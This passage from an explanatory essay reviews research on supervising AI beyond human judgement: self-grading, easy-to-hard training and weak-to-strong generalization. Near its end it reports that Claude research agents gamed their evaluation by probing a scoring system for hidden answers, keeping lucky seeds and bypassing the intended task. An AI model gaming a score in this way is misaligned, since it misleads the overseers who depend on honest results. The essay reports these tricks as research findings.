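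If the model is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority of 33 attempts is wrong at most 7 per cent of the time, and the majority of 65 is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If it is right only 30 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong at least 93 per cent of the time with 33 attempts and more than 99 per cent with 65. More votes make the result more certain in both cases, and without outside information nobody can generally tell which case applies. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that as the model is trained to optimise this reward for a question, the answer it initially favours becomes certain, even if it is wrong.

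### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

These results consider one question at a time, but training updates a model on many questions together. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, show that this can make wrong votes much less harmful. In their experiments, more than 99 per cent of the change in how the model answered a question came from the other questions. The combined update made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of the 76 questions where the majority was wrong.

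Whether the errors cancel depends on how much they have in common. Wilson and colleagues measure how far wrong votes push an update sideways, relative to the size of the update that correct answers would produce. As the number of questions in each update grows, this quantity approaches

ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g).

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority, s_e is the typical size of the error from such a question, and s_g is the typical size of a question's correct update. ρ_e and ρ_g measure how far the errors and the correct updates, respectively, point in a shared direction. If the errors have no shared direction, ρ_e is zero and the errors cancel, however many votes are wrong. If errors are as large and as closely aligned as correct updates, and 30 per cent of questions have a wrong majority, the sideways push is 0.3 times the size of the correct update, and adding more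 questions does not reduce the push.

Across five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within measurement precision. When the researchers reversed about 20 per cent of the correct ratings at random, the direction didn't change. When they reversed the same share using a rule based on answer length, the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one fell from about 1, meaning the same direction, to 0.29. With 31 per cent reversed this way, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

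In one self-grading run, the model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 training steps it was correct on 13 of those 66, even though the model never trained on them. This is strong evidence that self-grading can teach a model things that its own votes get wrong. But training on correct answers still worked better. The majority was right on 74.7 per cent of 500 test problems before training, 77.2 per cent after training on majority votes, and 84.5 per cent after training on correct answers. The runs were short and used a single model with 4 billion parameters.

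Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail where many errors share a source, such as a widespread misconception. The argument for oversight predicts harm in these same cases. A research agent's habit of treating overlapping studies as independent would be one such shared source of error.

### Training on what the model knows

Developers could limit self-grading to questions that the model can answer. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability was above 80 per cent, they trained the model on its own answer. Otherwise they used labels from a much smaller model, which they adjusted to agree better with the labels of similar questions.

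When the smaller model had 1.8 billion parameters, the larger one reached 90.6 per cent accuracy on a set of science questions, compared with 88.1 per cent when it trained only on the smaller model's labels and 93.4 per cent with correct labels. On two sets of reading questions, it reached 83.4 and 83.9 per cent, about 6 points below the results with correct labels. The predictions contributed to the gain, since removing them lowered the performance gap recovered on one of the reading sets from 45 to 21 per cent.

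To teach the model to recognize what it knew, Lang and colleagues compared its answers with the correct ones in other datasets and trained it to predict when they would match. They report that this skill carried over to new subjects and harder questions, though these still had known answers. For work that nobody can check, a developer would have to trust both the model's answer and its estimate of whether it knows the answer, after testing that estimate only on easier material.

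## Experiments that train on easy tasks and test on hard ones

Developers could train a model only on tasks whose results people can check, and rely on its skill and good conduct carrying over to harder tasks. Raters would then have far fewer chances to reward a flaw they can't see. If this worked well enough, nobody would need better ways of judging superhuman tasks, however far models surpassed people.

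### Amodei's case for broad training

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defended a broad version of this idea in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He compares reinforcement learning today with the earlier training of models to predict text. GPT-1, as he recalls, learned from a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. Models began to generalize with GPT-2, which learned from a broad collection of web pages. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model could continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to develop similarly. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks, hoping the model will generalize beyond them.

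Patel objected that putting so much weight on verifiable tasks suggests a lack of faith in generalization. Amodei replied that he is almost sure models will keep generalizing from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't, because he already sees them doing so substantially. He has some doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. If he is wrong, he expects models to master the verifiable tasks and many, but not all, of the others.

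Amodei cited no experiment in this exchange, but models do write well, which looks like the transfer he describes. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is transfer. They attribute a model's skill at writing, which people can judge reliably, to training on similar tasks with human feedback or the model's own critiques. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a model that had never trained on ratings of fuzzy work, but assistants are normally trained on many such ratings. Experiments in which researchers control what the model trains on are more informative, although much smaller.

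### Easy questions that work almost as well as hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, split four sets of questions by difficulty, trained models on the easy ones and tested them on the hard ones. The questions ranged from primary-school science to college-level physics and computer science. The researchers used six measures of how hard a question is for people, including school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps, and one based on how hard it is for models. To express the result, they calculated the "supervision gap recovered":

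(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised).

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions. "Easy" and "Hard" refer to the data it trained on, and "Unsupervised" means it had no training examples. If a model gets 50 per cent of the hard questions right without examples, 58 per cent with easy examples and 60 per cent with hard ones, training on easy data has recovered 8 of the 10 percentage points, or 80 per cent of the gap.

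With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, easy data recovered between 70 and 100 per cent on all six human measures. Easy data can even be better than hard data when labels are unreliable. In a test on college-level questions, it gave higher accuracy once 10 per cent of the easy labels and 20 per cent of the hard ones were wrong. Hase and colleagues conclude that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought.

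The most striking results came from putting only eight or ten worked examples in the model's prompt. Ten school questions are too few to teach a model college physics, and Hase and colleagues think the examples drew out knowledge it had already acquired from text. The examples did more than show the model the answer format, because trivially simple questions in the same format worked less well. This is encouraging when a model already knows the answer and needs only a prompt to give it, but much less so for the research agent with its ten papers, which may never have learned to recognise the kind of overlap that matters.

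The benefit also shrank as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74 per cent of the gap and training on third-grade examples recovered 57 per cent, which is still impressive for such easy material. But the measure compares two kinds of training, so a model can recover the whole gap and still get most hard questions wrong.

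### An evaluator trained on easy mathematics

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) suggested that an evaluator might generalize to hard problems better than the model that solves them, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. The experiments used MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty. The evaluator learned to judge solutions step by step from problems at levels 1 to 3, then scored solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5, for which it had seen no answers.

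They used the evaluator in two ways. In the simpler one, the solver wrote many solutions to each problem and the evaluator's scores determined how much each one counted in a vote. This beat an ordinary majority vote, and by more on the hard problems. In the other, the evaluator's scores served as the reward for reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues report plain accuracy instead of a share of a gap, because models trained only on easy problems sometimes did better than models trained on all of them, which would make such a share hard to interpret. These are the results for a solver with 7 billion parameters:

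| Training after the initial supervised stage | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO on easy problems, rewarding correct answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| PPO on all problems, with the evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO on easy problems, with the evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO on all problems, with the evaluator | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

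PPO and DPO are two algorithms for training a model on rewards or preferences. The best score was 34.0 per cent, slightly above the 33.0 per cent scored by an earlier model trained on all five levels. Most of the improvement was on easy problems. Accuracy on the hard problems in the test rose by 1.1 points, or about three more correct answers out of roughly 260. One of the two best runs never trained on hard problems. When DPO used the evaluator's verdicts on hard problems, accuracy at levels 4 and 5 fell below its starting point.

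The programming results were stronger. An evaluator trained on introductory problems chose the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. The share of interview-level problems solved rose from 3.3 to 10.7 per cent, and the share of competition-level problems solved rose from zero to 3 per cent. So evaluators trained on easy problems can also judge harder ones, at least well enough to choose between candidates.

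The mathematics experiment still depended on some answers to hard problems. Sun and colleagues decided when to stop training by measuring accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems that covered all five difficulty levels. A developer working on superhuman tasks would have no such set and, as with training against a weak judge, would not know when to stop.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They measured difficulty by how language models had actually performed, using published results from more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. Their method comes from educational testing, where it serves to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time. The chance that model j answers question i correctly is

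1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i)),

where θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of being right. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it is two units lower, 12 per cent. Fitting these numbers to the recorded answers puts every question in a benchmark on a single scale.

The researchers divided each benchmark into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They trained a model on one group at a time, tested it on the other nine and compared the results with the model's accuracy before this training. Gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, training on the easiest group helped with the next few, but results worsened quickly from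 about the middle of the scale. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either. Results were broadly similar across seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, but varied more between benchmarks. On ARC, a set of school science questions, there was almost no transfer in either direction. On school mathematics, Qwen models showed moderate transfer but Llama models did not.

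Kordi and colleagues give three reasons why the 2024 studies looked more favourable. First, questions that are hard for people are often not hard for models, so a "hard" set chosen by human standards contains many questions that are easy for a model. Most human measures of difficulty had little or no correlation with the new scale, and the highest correlation, for answer length in MATH, was only 0.56. Second, the earlier studies used two or three levels of difficulty, which hides what happens across a large gap. Third, the six benchmarks used by Kordi and colleagues cover a wider range of skills than the mathematics and programming that Sun's team studied.

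The results may also differ because the two teams used different models and training methods. Hase and colleagues got their main results from a model that had only learned to continue text, so a few examples could greatly improve how well it used what it knew. Kordi's team started with models that already followed instructions and retrained all their parameters on a single group of questions, which left less knowledge to draw out and more opportunity to do damage. The two teams also made different comparisons. Suppose training on hard data raises accuracy on hard questions by 1.0 point, and training on easy data raises it by 0.9 points. On Hase's measure, easy data achieves 90 per cent of the gain from hard data, while on Kordi's it produces a gain of less than a point.

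The gap that matters for oversight is between work people can check and work they can't, which corresponds more closely to how hard tasks are for people than to how hard they are for models. If many tasks beyond human judgement are easy for a model, training on checkable work could carry over to them even if Kordi's results are right. The results are a warning about tasks that are hard for both people and models, and developers would have trouble knowing which tasks those are.

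### When easy tasks stop teaching

Kordi and colleagues trained models to imitate given answers, so their results may not apply to reinforcement learning, where recent evidence is mixed. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (January 2026) describes a small model that learned to solve Rubik's Cubes scrambled with up to three turns and could then solve some with four or five. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), training on a small number of easy, labelled mathematics problems, combined with rounds of self-training, improved three models by 3.5 to 12.1 per cent, and the benefit extended to questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

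The most recent of these results is also the clearest sign that training data alone does not determine whether a model generalizes from easy tasks to hard ones. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) compares two models trained on two-box puzzles from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. One model learned to predict the board after each move, while the other learned only the moves. When they had to plan five moves at a time on puzzles with four boxes, the model that predicted the board solved 40 per cent and the other solved 2 per cent.

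Other studies found that training on easy tasks worked less well than training on hard ones. In *Chart-RL* (2026), a model trained on easy questions about charts soon got about 90 per cent of them right and then stopped improving, and its scores on two outside benchmarks fell by just over 1 per cent. Training on hard questions, of which it initially got 20 per cent right, raised its scores. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), hard tasks generally produced larger gains than easy ones, by 8.7 points in one simulated household. The best results mostly came from training on easy tasks first and then hard ones, which requires a reward for the hard tasks.

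Under DeepSeek-AI's formula, more and more easy questions might stop contributing to training as models improve. If all 16 answers to a question are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time gets all 16 answers right on about 19 per cent of questions. At 99 per cent, the figure is about 85 per cent.

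Developers can avoid this by choosing tasks that are hard to do but easy to check, such as difficult formal proofs, which is close to what Amodei has in mind. The model then has to apply the skill it learned on verifiable tasks to fuzzy ones, and the two kinds of task may differ in much more than difficulty.

### The same procedure in a different form

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tested a modest version of that step. Each problem was to find the shortest time in which someone could finish a job if steps that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time. To mow a lawn, for example, someone gets out the mower (5 minutes), checks the fuel (5) and the parts (15), starts the mower (5) and mows (60). The two checks can overlap, so the shortest time is 85 minutes. Solving the problem means finding the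 longest path through a diagram of the steps. The researchers wrote every problem in ordinary language, as a list of connections in a graph, and as a computer program, so that the same procedure solved all three versions.

Small models trained on the graphs or the programs generally became good at that version but did not reliably improve on the problems in ordinary language. One trained only on graphs added up all the times, which would give 90 minutes for the lawn. Training on graphs helped when training on ordinary language followed it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 78.2 per cent after 40 training steps on graphs and then 40 on ordinary language, compared with 69.8 per cent after 80 steps on ordinary language alone. Reversing the order gave 43.1 per cent.

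Training on the verifiable version therefore helped only when the model also trained on the version people cared about, with correct answers to that version as the reward. By contrast, when Lin and colleagues trained models on simple problems and tested them on more complicated ones in the same form, performance improved. Changing the form hindered the models more than increasing the difficulty did, even though the underlying procedure was identical. Moving from competition mathematics to judging a body of research changes both the form and the procedure.

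This doesn't refute Amodei. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers left out larger ones because those already did reasonably well without training. Each model also trained on only one kind of problem, whereas Amodei expects generalization to come from training on many. Lin and colleagues leave open whether training on more forms of a problem would help.

### Hard questions that people had already answered

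Like the experiments on raters, all of these experiments used hard tasks whose answers researchers knew or could check mechanically. Hase and colleagues say their results may not extend to questions that people cannot label reliably with any amount of effort, such as unsolved scientific problems. Kordi and colleagues give a similar caveat.

This limitation could make the results too optimistic, because the text a model learns from covers college science extensively, and neither team could rule out that it included some of the test questions. If easy examples work by drawing out knowledge the model learned from that text, they should work less well on subjects that nobody has yet written about correctly. The model trained on physics from before 1887 would still answer hard optics questions in terms of the aether, no matter how many easy ones it had practised on.

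The experiments also measure whether a model gets the answer right or completes the task. They don't show whether good conduct carries over, for instance whether a model that reports its mistakes on easy work would also report them on work nobody can check. Assuming the model is honest removes part of this worry, but an honest model may still fail to look for its mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test closer to the real difficulty, using questions that scientists settled only after the model's training data ends. Researchers would know the answers, but the model would not have seen them in training. Some of the questions would have divided or misled experts before they were settled.

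### How to know that an easy task stands in for a hard one

Even without a general answer, a developer might find a particular easy task that prepares a model well for a particular hard one. Bowkis and colleagues call the easy task a "training proxy" and the hard one the "true task". In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The proxy has clear right answers, which developers can find by running the tests. It also seems relevant to the true task, because a model that predicts the results well may have learned what drives other models' behaviour.

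But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, a model could predict their results perfectly without learning how to detect dishonesty. To find out, the developer would have to judge the experiments the model designs, and the developer used a proxy because nobody could judge those reliably. The same problem would arise if developers trained the research agent on small groups of papers whose overlaps experts already understood. The agent might do very well on these and still miss the assumption shared by its own ten papers, because no expert has noticed that kind of assumption.

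The match between proxy and true task, and the model's performance, must also hold up when the model moves from training to actual use. Bowkis and colleagues are less concerned about this, since developers can continue training on data from the model's use. They see two ways to establish that a proxy works in the first place: evaluating the true task better, or understanding generalization well enough to predict the result.

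Better evaluation still requires scalable oversight, though perhaps less of it. Developers could train on the proxy and use a labour-intensive method of oversight only to check that the skill has carried over. If they checked 100 randomly chosen outputs and found no errors, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below about 3 per cent. This would take far less work than rating every output used in training but, like the audits that Moya and colleagues propose, it works only if the reviewers can recognise a wrong output.

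### Whether a theory of generalization could replace oversight

Of these routes, only theory would avoid the need to judge the hard task. There is some reason to hope for such a theory, since engineers routinely calculate whether a bridge will bear a load that nobody has yet put on it. If a theory predicted a model's behavior outside its training equally well, it could justify relying on a proxy without anyone evaluating the true task, and the counterclaim would then be correct.

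Such a theory would have to explain why one model solved 40 per cent of the harder Sokoban puzzles and another solved 2 per cent after training on the same puzzles, and why reversing the order of training lowered the score of Lin's small model by 35 points. It would also need a way to measure how far the true task is from the training tasks. Kordi's scale can't do this because it requires knowing which answers are right, and school grades and experts' ratings aren't useful for tasks that no expert can do.

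Researchers could test the theory only on tasks with known answers. A long record of correct predictions across increasingly large gaps would be good evidence, especially if they made the predictions before running the experiments. But they would still have to judge whether the theory holds for gaps larger than any they could test. Bowkis and colleagues include judging how far results generalize beyond an experiment in their list of fuzzy tasks on which safety depends. If AI agents had developed the theory, people might be no better at judging it than at judging the agents' other work.

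Even so, a theory would reduce people's work, because they could examine it once, at length, instead of rating thousands of outputs. If the theory were mathematical, a proof checker could verify its derivations, but people would still have to judge whether its assumptions were true of the model they had trained.

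## Experiments in which a weak model teaches a stronger one

A developer can leave hard tasks out of training, which avoids mistaken ratings of those tasks but depends on skills carrying over from other tasks. Alternatively, the developer can train on the hard tasks with whatever ratings people can give, and rely on the model to end up better than its raters. This could work if the model already has the skill and the ratings only have to indicate which skill people want. For example, if someone sorts 100 proofs into sound and unsound and gets 20 wrong, it is still fairly clear that they are sorting by soundness and not, say, length.

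OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) announced a test of this idea and claimed that a GPT-2-level model could "elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities". The plan behind the research assumes that a pretrained model has no long-term goals and does not deceive its trainers, so it applies directly to an honest model.

### A small model in place of people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), who report the research in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had no superhuman model to study, so they worked by analogy. A small language model stood in for people, and a large one stood in for the superhuman system. For each task, the researchers took three steps:

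1. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes.
2. They trained the large model on these weak labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with ideal supervision. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is then

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score).

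Suppose the small model is right 60 per cent of the time, its student 75 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent. The student recovered 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. A student no more accurate than its teacher scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The tasks were answering 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, finding the best first move in chess puzzles, and reward modelling, or predicting which of several ChatGPT responses people had preferred.

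| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | A term that rewards confidence, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | A chain of models of increasing size, each teaching the next |
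| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training the student on the text of the responses first, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The students nearly always outperformed their teachers, which the researchers had no strong reason to expect from such simple training. But none of the improvements to the training worked on every task. OpenAI's claim about GPT-4 refers to the language questions, where the confidence term worked best.

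That term makes the student's training target a mixture of two answers:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer.

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own answer, rose to 0.75. If the teacher labels a statement true (1) and the student leans towards false (0), the target is 0.25, so training moves the student towards "probably false". This lets the student overrule the teacher, which helps when the student's own answer is usually right. Otherwise, the method has the same weakness as letting a model grade its own work.

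The poor result on reward modelling matters most for oversight, because a reward model turns people's judgements into a training signal. Burns and colleagues measured only how often the reward models predicted people's preferences. They did not use the models to train an assistant, which is when a rater's remaining errors can start to spread, and they list this step as future work.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

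*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a case simple enough to follow step by step. Its example is a hypothetical model that recognises dogs in photographs by their faces, which are easy to learn, or by their tails, which are harder because they are small or seldom visible.

Suppose the task is to tell dogs from cats in 1,000 photographs, half of each animal. In 500 only the face is visible, in 400 both face and tail, and in 100 only the tail. The teacher can classify faces but not tails, so it guesses on the 100 tail-only photographs and labels 950 of the 1,000 correctly. The 400 photographs that show both let the student learn which tails belong to dogs. The 50 wrong labels follow no pattern, so they do not teach it a competing rule. The student can therefore learn to label all 1,000 photographs correctly.

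The student's ability to outperform its teacher depends on having many examples in which the easy and hard clues occur together, and on stopping training in time. When Oh and colleagues trained a student until it reproduced every one of its teacher's labels, its error on new examples returned to roughly the teacher's level.

Now suppose the teacher calls every animal a cat when it can't see a face. It still labels 950 photographs correctly, because half of the 100 animals without a visible face are cats. But its 50 mistakes now follow a rule, which a student can learn if it can tell whether a face is visible. A student that learns this rule matches all 1,000 labels, while one that recognises tails matches only 950, so training favours copying the teacher's mistakes.

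Burns and colleagues found the same contrast. In one experiment, they built the teachers from a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could easily reproduce their mistakes, and the student hardly improved on its teachers. When they replaced the teachers' labels with equally accurate ones containing random mistakes, the student did much better than the labels it had trained on. They also made imitation trivial by adding the teacher's verdict to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

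Theorists express this through the "misfit" between student and teacher, which measures how far their answers differ after training. For a single teacher, a simple linear student that is able to represent the truth, and error measured as the average squared difference from the truth,

student's error = teacher's error − misfit.

Moses Charikar and co-workers established the relation between misfit and gain in 2024. For example, if the teacher's error is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is 1. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), Xu, Yao and colleagues prove a version with fewer restrictions on the student. According to Oh and colleagues, Hunter Lang and co-workers had reached a similar conclusion by another route, showing that a student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes.

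Misfit is a good sign only under assumptions like these. A student can also disagree with its teacher because it has misunderstood the task, and counting disagreements would not show whether it had.

A student that can fit its teacher's mistakes may not do so at first. On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall before it had seen every example once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling and about 15 on the language questions, but Burns and colleagues could identify the peak only by checking against correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long. It proves limits on the student's performance that depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration, meaning how well the teacher's confidence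 matches how often it is right.

### Two differences from human supervision

In the OpenAI experiments, larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This is one reason for optimism, because if the trend continued, a superhuman model would copy its supervisors' errors less often than today's models do.

Burns and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would continue when the supervisors are people. Their large models had never been trained to predict a small model's errors, but a model trained on human writing may be able to imitate human errors easily, like the human simulator in the vault example. The experiment that included the teacher's verdict in the question suggests that such a student would gain very little from its greater ability.

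The easy-to-hard experiments are also limited because the student's pretraining text probably included good human answers to questions much like those in the tests, whereas a superhuman model's knowledge might come from elsewhere and be harder to draw out.

Burns and colleagues used images to partly test whether weak labels can draw out knowledge that a model didn't get from worked answers. AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled photographs to train DINO, a newer model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6 per cent of the time and its student 64.2 per cent. The ceiling, the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels, was 74.9 per cent, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 0.42. This shows that weak labels can draw out such knowledge, but people are good at naming objects in photographs, and the student had already seen a great many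 objects.

For the research agent with its ten safety papers, both differences could matter. Suppose reviewers label collections of studies as independent or overlapping, and wrongly accept studies as independent whenever their methods look different. A more capable model trained on these labels might understand better than the reviewers what makes evidence overlap, and apply that understanding. But it could also learn the reviewers' rule, which is simple, familiar from human writing and fits their labels perfectly.

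### Teachers on unfamiliar ground

In OpenAI's experiments, the teacher learned its task from the same kind of examples that it later labelled, but human supervisors of a superhuman system would be judging work unlike anything they had learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) compares these supervisors to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. In its experiments, AlexNet learned from one collection of images, then labelled another to train a DINO model. The figures are percentages of correct answers on new images of the same kind as the student's training images.

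| Images the teacher had to label | Teacher | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, as in its training | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 |
| Wildlife at new camera sites | 43.8 | 46.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue samples from new hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images from a different period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 59.7 |

The student recovered about 60 per cent of the gap on familiar images and almost none on unfamiliar ones. In a further test with 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blurring, the student did worse than its teacher on 11. The results for text were less discouraging. On product reviews by unfamiliar customers, plain training recovered between 11 and 50 per cent of the gap, depending on the models.

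Jeon and colleagues developed a partial remedy that uses several teachers. The student first trains only on examples where all the teachers agree. It then trains on all the examples while learning how much weight to give each teacher. With three teachers, this raised the average PGR on the unfamiliar images from 1.8 to 16.1 per cent. The student usually gave most weight to the most accurate teacher, though it never saw the correct answers. But starting from what the teachers agree on does not protect against a mistake they all make. In most of the experiments the teachers differed only in their random starting points, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the variety of human experts.

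A student can fail to beat its teacher merely because the mix of cases differs between the teacher's training data and the data it labels for the student. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of pictures of cows, usually in pastures, and camels, usually in deserts. A teacher that relies partly on the background can do well on typical pictures but mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Let η_ℓ be the share of such unusual pictures in the teacher's training data and η_u their share in the pictures it labels for the student. In the paper's mathematical model, the student always beats its teacher if the two shares are equal and there are enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may not beat its teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows. If 10 per cent of the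 teacher's training pictures were unusual, this quantity is nine times as large when the student's share is 40 per cent as when it is 20 per cent.

Something similar could happen to people who review research. They learned to review on papers by separate human teams, where two studies with different methods usually did provide independent evidence. If one AI agent writes all the papers, hidden overlap between studies may be much more common, and assuming that different methods mean independent evidence would mislead reviewers more often. Liu and colleagues reduced the damage in their experiments by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, but this again relies on the student being right when it is confident.

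*Trust Functions* (2026) draws similar conclusions from earlier research. Students inherit systematic mistakes unless the data happen to allow correction, and they can fail to learn parts of a task that the teacher cannot represent. In the dog example, that would happen if no photograph showed a face and a tail together, since the labels would then provide no reliable information about tails. Confidently wrong labels can make training fail altogether when the data change.

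### Why an accurate teacher may be a poor one

A developer might respond by choosing the most accurate supervisors available. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why this can be the wrong choice. They study linear students and squared errors. In the simplest version,

student's error = floor + the part of the teacher's error that the student inherits,

where the floor is the error the student would make even with correct labels. In one of their examples, teachers with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. These numbers could arise from a floor of 2 and a teacher's error made up of two parts, worth 4 and 1. If the student can't reproduce the larger part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can't reproduce the smaller part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, and it is worse than its teacher.

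The developer could not find out which case applies by collecting more unlabelled data. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same questions, teachers' answers and students' answers, but different correct answers. In one, the student trained on the first teacher's labels has an error 1 point larger than that teacher's, and in the other its error is 3 points smaller. Any method without access to correct labels does no better than a coin toss in at least one of the two situations. Moya and colleagues' proof about imperfect checkers relies on the same kind of ambiguity.

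Correct labels resolve it, and a developer may need only a few. The number needed to decide how much to trust each of several teachers depends mainly on how many teachers there are and how much is still unknown about them, not on how complex the student is.

Nobody yet knows how often, in practice, a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its value to the student. Jeon and colleagues found that more accurate teachers produced more accurate students, but their teachers had much in common. The teachers' errors were therefore probably similar in structure, and accuracy may have been the main difference between them. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai used only synthetic data in their experiments, and their theory does not cover the full retraining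 of a neural network.

### Nine Claude agents and a score to raise

AI agents have since found better methods than those tested in 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its own models research the problem. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both this study and the one at OpenAI. The teacher was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion. The main task was to choose the better of two chat responses.

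Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each given a different, deliberately vague suggestion of where to start. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared findings and code. After five days and 800 cumulative hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000, they reached a PGR of 0.97.

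The comparison isn't quite even, because the people tuned known methods while the agents could invent their own. Still, the agents' ideas make sense in light of the theory. One method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example from the teacher's confidence and whether the student's initial answer agrees, then corrects the labels accordingly. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal representations for a pattern that separates true from false. It gives less weight to examples where this pattern contradicts the teacher, then adjusts the student so that its judgment stays the same when the two responses swap places. Much of the improvement in such methods comes from the student's existing knowledge, so they share the limits of methods that search for mutually consistent labels.

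The agents also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, where the task was to judge solutions, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- In programming, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. They also worked out which solutions came from the same AI model, and which models tended to be right.
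- Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest result.
- Some extracted hidden answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, says that the company detected and disqualified them. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set "essentially" a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Choosing the best of many attempts inflates a score. If luck alone moves a method's PGR by about 0.05 from one run to the next, the best of 100 runs will be about 0.125 above the average.

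Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers applied the two methods they had selected to mathematics and programming, adjusting only the methods' settings. The best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, and the programming score was still twice what the people had managed. The second scored 0.75 in mathematics but worsened programming results. It relied heavily on the student's unaided answers, which were much weaker for code.

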